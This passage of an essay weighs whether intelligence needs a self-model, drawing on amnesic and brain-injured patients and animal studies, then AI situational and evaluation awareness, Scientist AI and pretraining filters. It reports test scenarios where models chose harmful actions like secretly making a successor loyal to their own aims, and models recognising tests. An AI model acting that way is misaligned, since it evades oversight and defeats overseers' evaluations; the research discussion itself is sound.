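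Patients with smaller losses are a better comparison. *Focal CA3 hippocampal subfield atrophy following LGI1 VGKC-complex antibody limbic encephalitis* describes people whose immune systems had attacked the hippocampus. When they talked about their lives, they gave 49 percent fewer details of events than healthy people, but just as many facts. Sixteen of them averaged 0.9 standard deviations above the norm on intelligence tests, equivalent to an IQ of about 113.

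Some healthy people have apparently never been able to relive their past. In 2015 Daniela Palombo, Brian Levine and colleagues described three adults with this condition, severely deficient autobiographical memory, who did well on most cognitive tests and led ordinary lives. *Fragments of Self* (Salim, Dickson and Collings, 2026) describes a 60-year-old military veteran who knew about his childhood and service mainly from what family and friends had told him. He had no trouble managing his life and scored 95 out of 100 on a cognitive test, but the test screens for dementia, so his score does not show how intelligent he was. A scan found what was probably an air-gun pellet below his right eye socket, which he could not explain, so an old injury may have contributed to his condition.

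These lifelong cases suggest that a person can become intelligent without vivid memories of her own past, which K.C.'s case cannot show. They support the dispensability view and the minimal view only with regard to autobiographical memory, since these people still know who they are and what they are good at.

### Deficits that patients cannot see

Anosognosia is a lack of awareness of one's own disability. A woman whose left side is paralysed after a stroke may insist that she can clap her hands. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* links poor awareness of one's own cognitive deficits to damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes.

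In 2004 Anthony Marcel and colleagues asked paralysed patients how well they could do two-handed tasks, such as tying a knot. Some rated themselves highly, but some of these patients gave a lower rating when asked how well the examiner would manage in the patient's present condition. They seem to have had the relevant information without applying it to themselves.

Of the losses described here, unawareness of one's own disability gives the necessity view the most support. The patient may reason well about politics or money, but she falls when she gets out of bed because her plan depends on a false belief about her legs. A hiker who overestimates how far she can jump makes the same kind of mistake. The patient's errors are confined to decisions that involve the disability, though, so the condition impairs her competence in one area rather than her general intelligence. She also has a self-model,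 though an inaccurate one, and may be worse off than someone who had no belief about her legs and tested them before standing up.

### Patient R

Neuroscientists have proposed several regions as the basis of self-awareness, including the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. In 1980 a brain infection destroyed most of all three regions in a college-educated man known as patient R. He lost about 90 percent of his insula and 99 percent of his anterior cingulate cortex. He also has severe amnesia and can't smell or taste. His intelligence is in the normal range, and Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) report in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* that his language, attention and working memory are also normal.

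Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, tested R's self-awareness when he was 57. They secretly rubbed black eye shadow on his nose with a tissue, then kept him busy for 15 minutes so that he would forget the tissue. When he returned to the mirror, he wiped his nose and said, "I wonder how that got there?" He also picked himself out without error in photographs taken between the ages of 5 and 55. When the researchers cropped the photographs to show only faces, he recognised himself in 8 of 16, but he never mistook anyone else for himself.

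R could also tell which events he was causing. Like most people, he found his own touch less ticklish than an experimenter's. In another test he moved a box across a screen with a mouse, but was not told that for part of the time the mouse had no effect. His estimates of his control matched those of healthy people.

His knowledge of himself was less accurate where it depended on recent memory. He described himself as introverted, while his mother and sister, who had watched him become outgoing after the illness, called him extraverted. He gave nearly the same answers a year later. He knew his memory was bad, but not how bad. He was sure he could smell, but when blindfolded he could not identify a lemon under his nose. When the blindfold came off, he said he could smell it and explained his earlier failure by saying, "I guess sight makes things easier."

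R's intelligence and most of his self-awareness survived, so his case does not directly support any of the four views, but it does show that a brain scan cannot establish that somebody has lost a self-model. Philippi and colleagues suggest that self-awareness depends on a network that includes the brainstem, the thalamus and regions near the back of the brain, most of which R still has. If they are right, an injury that removed the whole reflective self-model would probably be large enough to damage general intelligence too, whether or not either depends on the other. It would therefore be hard to find a person who had lost the reflective self-model but kept general intelligence intact.

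### E.V.R.

E.V.R. was a successful accountant known for his prudence. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large tumour pressing on his frontal lobes, and the operation damaged both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Three months later he went back to work. He then left his job to go into business with a man his employer had fired, and lost all his savings (Loring and Meador, 2006, *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*). Several other employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and a second marriage also failed. He could spend a whole day shaving and washing his hair, and he kept five broken television sets and bags of empty juice cans.

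Two years after the operation, his verbal IQ was 120, higher than about 91 percent of people, and his performance IQ, which measures skills such as arranging patterns, was 108. His memory score was 140. He did well on a card-sorting test that people with frontal damage often fail. One evaluator concluded that his problems were emotional and that psychotherapy could treat them.

E.V.R. also gave sensible answers to questions about other people's lives. When asked about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a man for having once eaten human flesh to survive, he said that a psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient, not to judge him. He could work out what a person ought to do but did not act on such knowledge in his own life.

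E.V.R. may have lost his practical intelligence because he lost his self-model. Antonio Damasio, one of the neurologists who studied him, has a theory that would support a version of this explanation. He thinks that the body reacts to a risky choice, with a faster heartbeat for example, and that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex uses such reactions to steer people away from bad options. On this theory, E.V.R. could no longer use information about his own bodily state. A rival explanation is that the damage made him worse at learning from reward and punishment, which concerns the value of the options and need not involve a self-model. Loring and Meador report no test of how accurately he judged himself, so we cannot tell from his case which explanation is right. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) place him among several patients whose behaviour changed in similar ways after damage to the same region.

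E.V.R.'s case is much better evidence about IQ tests, which did not detect the impairment that led him to lose his career, his savings and two marriages. Other patients' lives have improved while their scores barely changed. A young man called K.M. became violent after a head injury and severe epilepsy. Surgeons removed about a third of his frontal lobes, and his IQ went from 83 to 94, perhaps partly because he took a different version of the test. He became pleasant company and later served in the army. A normal IQ in someone like K.C. therefore does not show whether he could cope with the unstructured problems that general intelligence includes. E.V.R.'s case weakens the evidence for the dispensability view even if his trouble did not come from a damaged self-model. If it did, his case also supports the necessity view.

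### When the sense of self fades

People with depersonalisation feel detached from their own thoughts and bodies, as if they were watching themselves from outside, but they know that this is only a feeling. In 2000 Orna Guralnik, Daphne Simeon and a colleague compared 15 patients with 15 healthy people. The two groups had similar IQs, but the patients did worse on some tests of attention, short-term memory and spatial reasoning. Someone who complains that her hands do not feel like hers still represents her hands and knows whose they are. Her self-model is still in place, so depersonalisation shows only that normal intelligence does not need the usual feeling of being oneself.

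Some people who take high doses of psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin report that their sense of being a separate self disappeared while sights, sounds and thoughts continued. Metzinger draws on reports like these, but they are poor evidence about intelligence. In 2018 Frederick Barrett and colleagues gave psilocybin to 20 volunteers, and their working memory got worse as the dose rose. The drug changes so much else in the brain that nobody can attribute the decline to the missing sense of self, and a person at the height of the experience is too affected by the drug to take an IQ test.

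A milder suspension of self-representation happens during skilled activity. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi interviewed climbers, chess players and surgeons who said they stopped thinking about themselves when fully absorbed, a state he called flow. Their performance did not suffer, and attention to oneself can make performance worse. Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and colleagues showed this in 2002 with experienced footballers who dribbled a ball around cones. With their better foot, the players were slower when they had to track which side of the foot had touched the ball than when they had to listen for a particular word. With their weaker foot, they did better when they attended to the movement.

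Flow supports part of the dispensability view, since people can do difficult things without reflecting on themselves. But a climber in flow still reaches only for holds that suit the length of her arms, so her bodily self-model is working, and she can use her reflective self-model again if a hold breaks. I.W., by contrast, has to attend to every movement and cannot rely on habit.

### How far an adult's loss can count

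Most of these patients lost part of their self-model late, so they may have needed it earlier to learn the language, planning and social rules that survived. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* describes two people whose histories suggest that timing matters. Both had prefrontal damage from early childhood, one after being run over by a car at 15 months and the other after surgery to remove a tumour at 3 months. As adults they lied, stole and could not hold a job. Unlike E.V.R., they could not explain how people ought to behave, presumably because they had never learned it. Nobody has shown that a missing self-model was the reason, but these cases are grounds for not assuming that a child could develop normally without something an adult can lose.

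None of these cases removes every grade of self-model. I.W. knows his own mind and history, K.C. could describe his character, and R recognises his face and knows that he forgets. Each case is evidence that intelligence does not need the particular thing that person lost. Combined, the cases do not show that intelligence would survive the loss of every grade, because one grade may compensate for another, as K.C.'s knowledge of facts about himself partly made up for his missing memories.

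Better measures of intelligence would make such cases more informative. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess sent three patients with frontal injuries to a shopping street with a list of errands and a few rules. All three had average or high IQs, but they left errands undone and broke rules far more often than healthy people did. If people with severely deficient autobiographical memory did as well as everyone else on unfamiliar tasks of this kind, that would be much stronger evidence than IQ scores that intelligence does not require that part of the self-model.

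## What the biological evidence implies for capable AI that lacks awareness of itself

K.C. kept his intellect after he lost every memory of events in his own life, and ravens solve varied puzzles although none of the ten that researchers tested tried to touch a mark on its own body when shown a mirror. Such cases suggest that high competence can exist without a reflective self-model. If so, engineers might be able to build a highly capable AI system that lacks situational awareness. This would appeal to developers because such a system could not tell a test from real use, so its behaviour in tests would be a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

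*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates situational awareness with a prompt that asks a system to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. Knowing that AIs exist is not enough for the system to reply in German, because it also has to apply that knowledge to itself.

The inference from biology to AI has several gaps. K.C. grew up with a full self-model and kept part of it, and no animal has shown anything like the range of human problem-solving. The ability an animal lacks may also differ from the one a developer wants to leave out. Ravens failed the mirror test, yet they hid their food faster when an open peephole meant that another raven might be watching. Their failure at the mirror therefore gives little reason to expect that an AI without self-recognition would behave the same whether or not anyone is watching.

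### What each view predicts for such a system

| View | Could a generally intelligent system lack situational awareness? | What a developer who tried to build one should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Only in part, since it would still have to represent its own abilities and goals | It copes with fewer kinds of problem as its self-knowledge shrinks |
| Dispensability | Yes | It does badly only on tasks that are about itself |
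| Minimal | Yes, if it represents what its own actions do | It does badly if it loses track of its actions |
| By-product | Yes, but ordinary training tends to produce the awareness anyway | Self-knowledge keeps coming back unless something prevents it |

Even if general intelligence requires a self-model, a developer could leave some facts about the system out of it. Minsky thought a planner had to represent its goals and resources, but these don't include who built it or whether somebody is testing it. A system could accurately estimate its skill at algebra without knowing anything about its developer. Its self-model could also be false. People with anosognosia have detailed but mistaken beliefs about what their bodies can do, and an AI system might likewise represent itself as a human clerk.

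### Where the self-knowledge comes from

Animals learn about themselves mainly by moving, feeling the results, and interacting with one another. A language model has no body that moves and feels, but it can learn about its own kind from writing, which no animal can do.

Training data can contain a lot of writing about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built a filter to find web text about AI or about hostile non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000, and it flagged 9.3 percent of the data they had collected for training. Some of that text concerned only fictional villains, but a model trained to predict the rest will learn a good deal about systems like itself.

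The economy argument is therefore weak here. A language model learns about AI in the same way it learns about whales or tax law, and the developer has to make an extra effort to keep information about AI out.

Developers also give a model instructions that describe it. Telling a model that it is an AI assistant connects what it has learned about AI assistants to the system now producing the answer. A toddler at a mirror has to discover a similar connection for herself.

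Tice and colleagues showed that this connection affects behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters, which is small by current standards, and told each one that it was an AI. In each test scenario, the model then chose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own aims. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for one trained on the filtered text. The models evidently applied what they had read about AIs to the character they were asked to play, as an actor does with a part, so the result doesn't show that they represented themselves.

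Training on long tasks is a third source. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model in a loop that plans, calls tools, reads the results and tries again. The agent has to maintain information such as what its tools do and what its own abilities and limits are. An agent that loses track of which files it has changed will often fail, so training that rewards success also rewards keeping a record of its own actions. This is the closest parallel to an animal's body, because the agent acts and then observes what changed.

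### The grades of self-model in an AI system

*Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI cognition into three levels: physical, where a system represents only its surroundings; social, where it also represents other agents; and self-referential, where it also represents its own states and decisions. The self-referential level covers several abilities, and people and animals can have some of them without others, so the four grades of self-model allow a closer comparison.

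| Grade of self-model | Counterpart in an AI system | Biological cases that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Information about what its outputs and tools do, and how much text it can handle at once | Bumblebees at slots; I.W., who lost the feeling in his limbs |
| Recognition of one's own image | Picking out its own writing | Ravens, macaques and cleaner wrasse at mirrors; people who cannot recognise faces |
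| Knowledge of one's own mental states | Accurate confidence in its answers; reports on its internal processing | Monkeys that decline memory tests; people with anosognosia |
| Autobiographical knowledge | Facts about its training, its developer and its past sessions | K.C.; people who cannot relive their past |

The biological evidence is most useful for the last of these grades. The cases of K.C. and of people who have never been able to relive their past suggest that a capable AI could do without a record of its own history. The evidence is least useful for the bodily grade, because no generally intelligent animal clearly lacks a bodily self-model.

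Recognising a test has no single counterpart in the table. A system might do it from what it knows about itself or from the style of the questions, much as a dog responds to whether a person's back is turned. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, summarised in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), supports the second possibility. Models' judgements about whether a scenario was genuine agreed closely with people's, and the signs of a test included testing jargon, a tool for submitting answers and unusually formal exchanges. These are all facts about tests, so a system might still recognise many tests even if its developer removed all its self-knowledge.

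Developers could aim for a system with little self-knowledge by leaving that information out from the start or by removing it from a finished system. Animals and infants are relevant to the first approach, while K.C. and other adults with brain injuries are relevant to the second. Like those adults, a model whose self-knowledge had been erased by engineers might still depend on skills it had learned with the help of that knowledge.

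### Whether self-knowledge rises with capability

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 14,381 items covering metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, and smaller or older models generally did worse.

The total is a poor measure of self-knowledge, however. Li and colleagues count understanding cause and effect and planning how to rearrange coloured blocks as situational awareness, though neither requires information about oneself. On some of the other measures, a model can score well without self-knowledge. One test asks a model a hard question and then asks whether it knows how to solve it. The model scores if it was right and says yes, or if it was wrong and says no. A model that gets 10 percent of the questions right and always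 says no would score 90 percent. Another test asks questions such as which ice cream flavour the model likes best, ten times each, and scores the consistency of the answers. Seven answers of vanilla and three of chocolate score 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a program that could only print "vanilla" would score a perfect 1.

Scores on the four parts tend to rise together. Across the 18 models, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was between 6.8 and 9.6 on each part and 6.5 on the average of all four. If the parts were unrelated, averaging them would have cut the spread to about 4. A spread of 6.5 implies that the parts correlate at between 0.4 and 0.7. This resembles the g factor in people, and as with g, the cause of the correlation is uncertain. A model that reads carefully and reasons well should do better on almost any written test, including one about itself. Li and colleagues conclude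 that progress in reasoning does not necessarily bring progress in awareness.

The study also tested 36 people on 153 of the items. The best model scored 66.8 and a group of engineers scored 66.7, while the median model scored 57.9. Most models did much worse than people on metacognition and self-awareness. The median model beat people only at judging whether a piece of text came from training, testing or real use. People presumably have far less practice at this, but it is the ability that worries safety researchers most. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so we can infer little from its scores about the strongest systems of late 2026.

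Evidence from a single system is more direct, because comparing a system with its earlier self removes many of the differences that make comparisons between companies' models hard to interpret. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that a measure of evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one training run. The by-product view predicts a rise like this, but the system may have learned about tests rather than about itself, and one run cannot show which part of the training caused the rise.

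Researchers have also looked for introspection, meaning reports about a system's own processing that draw on that processing. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* cites work by Betley and colleagues on models that had learned to take risky options or write insecure code. The models could describe these habits without being trained to. Web text about AI can't easily explain this, because the habits were specific to those models. If the finding is right, filtering text about AI out of the training data would still leave models one source of self-knowledge.

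Other results suggest that models make poor use of such information. Upreti and colleagues' MIRROR study tested 16 models from eight laboratories. The models' self-knowledge often failed to carry over to new subjects or to change after feedback, and all of them failed to predict how well they would do on tasks that combined several skills. Other work has found that a model's stated confidence is related to whether it is right, but models often do not act on that confidence. Some patients with anosognosia likewise seem to have information about their disability that they do not apply to themselves.

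Capability and self-knowledge therefore seem to have risen together in language models, as we would expect if either the necessity view or the by-product view is right. The models also do varied work despite patchy self-knowledge, which counts against any version of the necessity view that requires accurate self-knowledge.

### Systems that excel without it

Some programs have no use for information about themselves. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, mention systems that beat every human at the board game Go. Such a program has to represent the stones, the rules and the likely consequences of a move, but representing its developer or its training would not help it win. Upreti and colleagues make a similar point about a program that summarises a document in a single step, which has little use for long-term memory or self-monitoring.

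Like the cuckoo chick, these programs show that skill in one domain does not require a reflective self-model, even when that skill is superhuman. But a Go program cannot give directions or mend a tap. Bengio and colleagues also point out that AI abilities advance unevenly, superhuman in some areas and weak in others, so there may be no definite moment when a system becomes general. A developer who wants to keep a system without self-knowledge might therefore add one useful skill after another without noticing when self-knowledge began to matter.

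### The "Scientist AI" proposal

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a capable system that differs from today's AI agents mainly in having no goals. They define an agent as a system that observes its surroundings and acts to achieve something. Its degree of agency depends on its intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances, the range of things it can do. A fully paralysed person may be very intelligent but has almost no affordances.

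Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. One part, a world model, would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Asked why a patient has a rash, for example, it might assign a 70 percent probability to a new drug, 20 percent to an infection and 10 percent to other causes. A system trained to please the doctor might instead give the answer she wants to hear.

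A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. If a system publishes a prediction about an election, voters may react to it, and a system that scored well by influencing voters would be acting on the world. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that the system could predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence.

This design retains some self-knowledge. To predict a world without itself, the system needs to identify which part of the real world to leave out, although it could represent that part as it would any other machine. Bengio and colleagues also want it to learn how far to trust its own outputs, which is metacognition. AIXI's inability to recognize its own vulnerability would matter much less in a system that never acts.

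Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the system. Somebody could ask it how to build a weapon, follow its advice, report what happened and ask what to do next. The person and the system together would form an agent, and the reports would give the system a record of what its advice had done. The researchers say preventing this would require technical safeguards, tight security and laws. They thus concede that the design protects against accidents much better than against deliberate misuse.

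Goals might also develop in training without anyone intending it. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on the system's effects on the world. They favour an objective with a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so that more computing power should bring the system closer to it. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and any real system will only approximate the solution, with errors that might matter.

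Companies may also prefer agents because agents can do more. Bengio and colleagues answer that a Scientist AI could design experiments without carrying them out, and could check agents' actions by estimating how likely each action is to cause harm. Society would then still have capable agents with situational awareness, and its safety would depend on how accurate those estimates were.

The by-product view raises a different problem. A system built to explain all available data will also explain data about AI, and it might infer what sort of system it is from the questions it receives. Bengio and colleagues reasonably answer that a system can understand deception and predict how deceptive agents will behave without having goals of its own. The proposal's safety therefore depends on the system having no goals, not on whether it knows what it is, and evidence about ravens or amnesic patients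 has little bearing on whether the proposal would work.

### Ignorance as a safety measure

Some developers might try to keep an agent ignorant instead. Tice and colleagues think there may be a case for filtering out especially sensitive text, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because a model could use it to tell when someone is observing it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could limit an agent to one field of knowledge or to short plans, which would give it less use for self-knowledge but also make it less general.

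Tice and colleagues also found evidence against relying on a model's ignorance to keep it safe. They trained another model on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced difficult choices and behaved well. It chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the model trained on filtered text. They suggest that the filtered text contained almost no such situations, so the model trained on it had no good example to follow. If so, a system with information about what it is and how it should behave may be safer than one without it, at least on questions this simple.

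### What a system without self-knowledge would lose

A system's ability to notice its own mistakes is particularly valuable on long tasks. Upreti and colleagues cite TRIP-Bench, a set of travel-planning tasks that can require more than 150 tool calls. Systems succeed at most half the time on the easy tasks and less than 10 percent of the time on the hardest. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1 percent of its steps, and any mistake left uncorrected ruins the task. Its chance of getting through 150 steps is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 percent. If it catches and repairs four out of five mistakes, the rate of uncorrected mistakes falls to 0.2 percent per step, and its chance rises to about 74 percent.

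But an agent can often catch a mistake without representing itself. If a program it has written crashes, the error message shows that something is wrong with the program. The agent can then try a different approach without representing itself as an AI or as the program's author, just as a builder can straighten a crooked wall without knowing who built it.

The loss would be greater where no error message appears, as when someone asks for the dose of a rare medicine. A system with an accurate estimate of its own reliability could decline or look up the answer, while one without it might confidently give a wrong dose.

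Upreti and colleagues propose a separate layer that monitors an agent's whole run, estimates where the agent's knowledge is weak and intervenes when something goes wrong. The language model inside the loop could lack information about its own limits while the monitoring layer tracked them. Whether the combined system has a self-model depends on where one draws its boundary, as with the brain and body of a shivering mammal. The practical advantage is that developers could inspect the monitoring layer and decide exactly what information it holds.

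A useful system needs an estimate of its own reliability much more than it needs to recognise tests or know facts about its developer. If a system can have one of these kinds of self-knowledge without the others, a developer could keep the first and leave out the rest. Hampton's experiments with monkeys suggest that this is possible, because the monkeys seem to monitor their memories without anything like a life story. It may be difficult in language models, though, because the kinds of awareness measured in AwarenessBench have tended to improve together.

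### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether general ability depends on self-knowledge by training two AI systems in the same way, except that one receives no information about itself, and then comparing them on a wide range of tasks. This kind of experiment is out of the question with children and hard to do with ravens. Tice and colleagues came closest to it by comparing a model trained on filtered text with an unfiltered counterpart. On seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, the filtered model averaged 0.48 and the unfiltered one 0.49. The largest gap, 0.28 against 0.33, was on a test of how words are spelled and built from characters, which has no obvious connection with self-knowledge.

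The result suggests that a small model loses little when most text about AI is removed from its training data, but it doesn't settle whether general intelligence requires a self-model. The filter left in basic facts about AI, and both models later trained on the same 2.15 million conversations, which may have restored some self-knowledge. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so chance could explain the 0.01 gap or hide a larger difference. Their models were also too weak for long tasks with tools, where self-knowledge should matter most.

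Another group of models was trained on text so old that it contains almost nothing about AI. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text published before 1931, and a "modern twin" on web text with the same design and the same amount of computing. The old-text model did worse on average, even on questions that would have made sense in 1930, but about as well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Given a few examples of computer programs, models of this kind could write simple ones, though far less often than their modern counterparts. One wrote a decoding function for a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus in the encoding function.

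The twins differ in much more than information about AI. Scanned books contain many misread words, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on careful human transcriptions. The filtering also let some information about the United Nations reach the model. Its chat version learned from a modern AI system's judgements, so it could have picked up modern ideas of how an assistant behaves.

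Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, avoided most of that last problem. When they trained their model to follow instructions, they accepted only answers made up of words from a pre-1913 source document and a short list of common function words. Their model answered 43.3 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly, while a smaller modern model answered 77.4 percent correctly. The two models were not matched, and a model that has read no science since 1913 is at a disadvantage on such questions. Their method would still be useful in a matched experiment, because it shows how to teach a model to hold a conversation without giving it much modern information.

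A better experiment would use three collections of modern text of equal size. One would be complete, one would lack text about AI, and one would lack text about an unrelated subject of similar size, such as medicine. The third is needed because removing any subject may make a model do slightly worse on broad tests. Tice and colleagues replaced the text they removed with repeated documents, so the filtered model had about 9 percent less distinct text to learn from in the main stage of training.

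Researchers would then train the models on long tasks. Half would see a record of their earlier steps labelled as their own, and half would see their record labelled as the work of an unnamed predecessor. If both halves did equally well, the models would need the record but would not need to represent the actions in it as theirs. The final tests should include unfamiliar problems and several separate measures of self-knowledge, because a single failed test proves little.

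| Result for the models trained without information about themselves | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| They match the others on broad tasks and still fail every test of self-knowledge | Dispensability, or the minimal view if they keep track of their own actions |
| They match the others but turn out to have acquired self-knowledge anyway | By-product |
| They fall behind only when they also lose the record of earlier steps | Minimal |
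| They fall well behind on unfamiliar problems, and further than models that lost another subject | Necessity |

If the models recovered their self-knowledge and then matched the others, the result would also be consistent with the necessity view, because the recovery might explain their success. Researchers would have to find and suppress the new self-knowledge, then test the models again.

Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 chip-hours on high-end AI chips. Five runs with each of the three collections would take about 300,000 chip-hours at that size, not counting any training on long tasks. The result might also depend on model size, since a small model may do without self-knowledge only because it can't yet attempt the problems where self-knowledge would help. Large AI companies could afford to repeat the experiment at several sizes and see whether the gap between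 the models grows with size.
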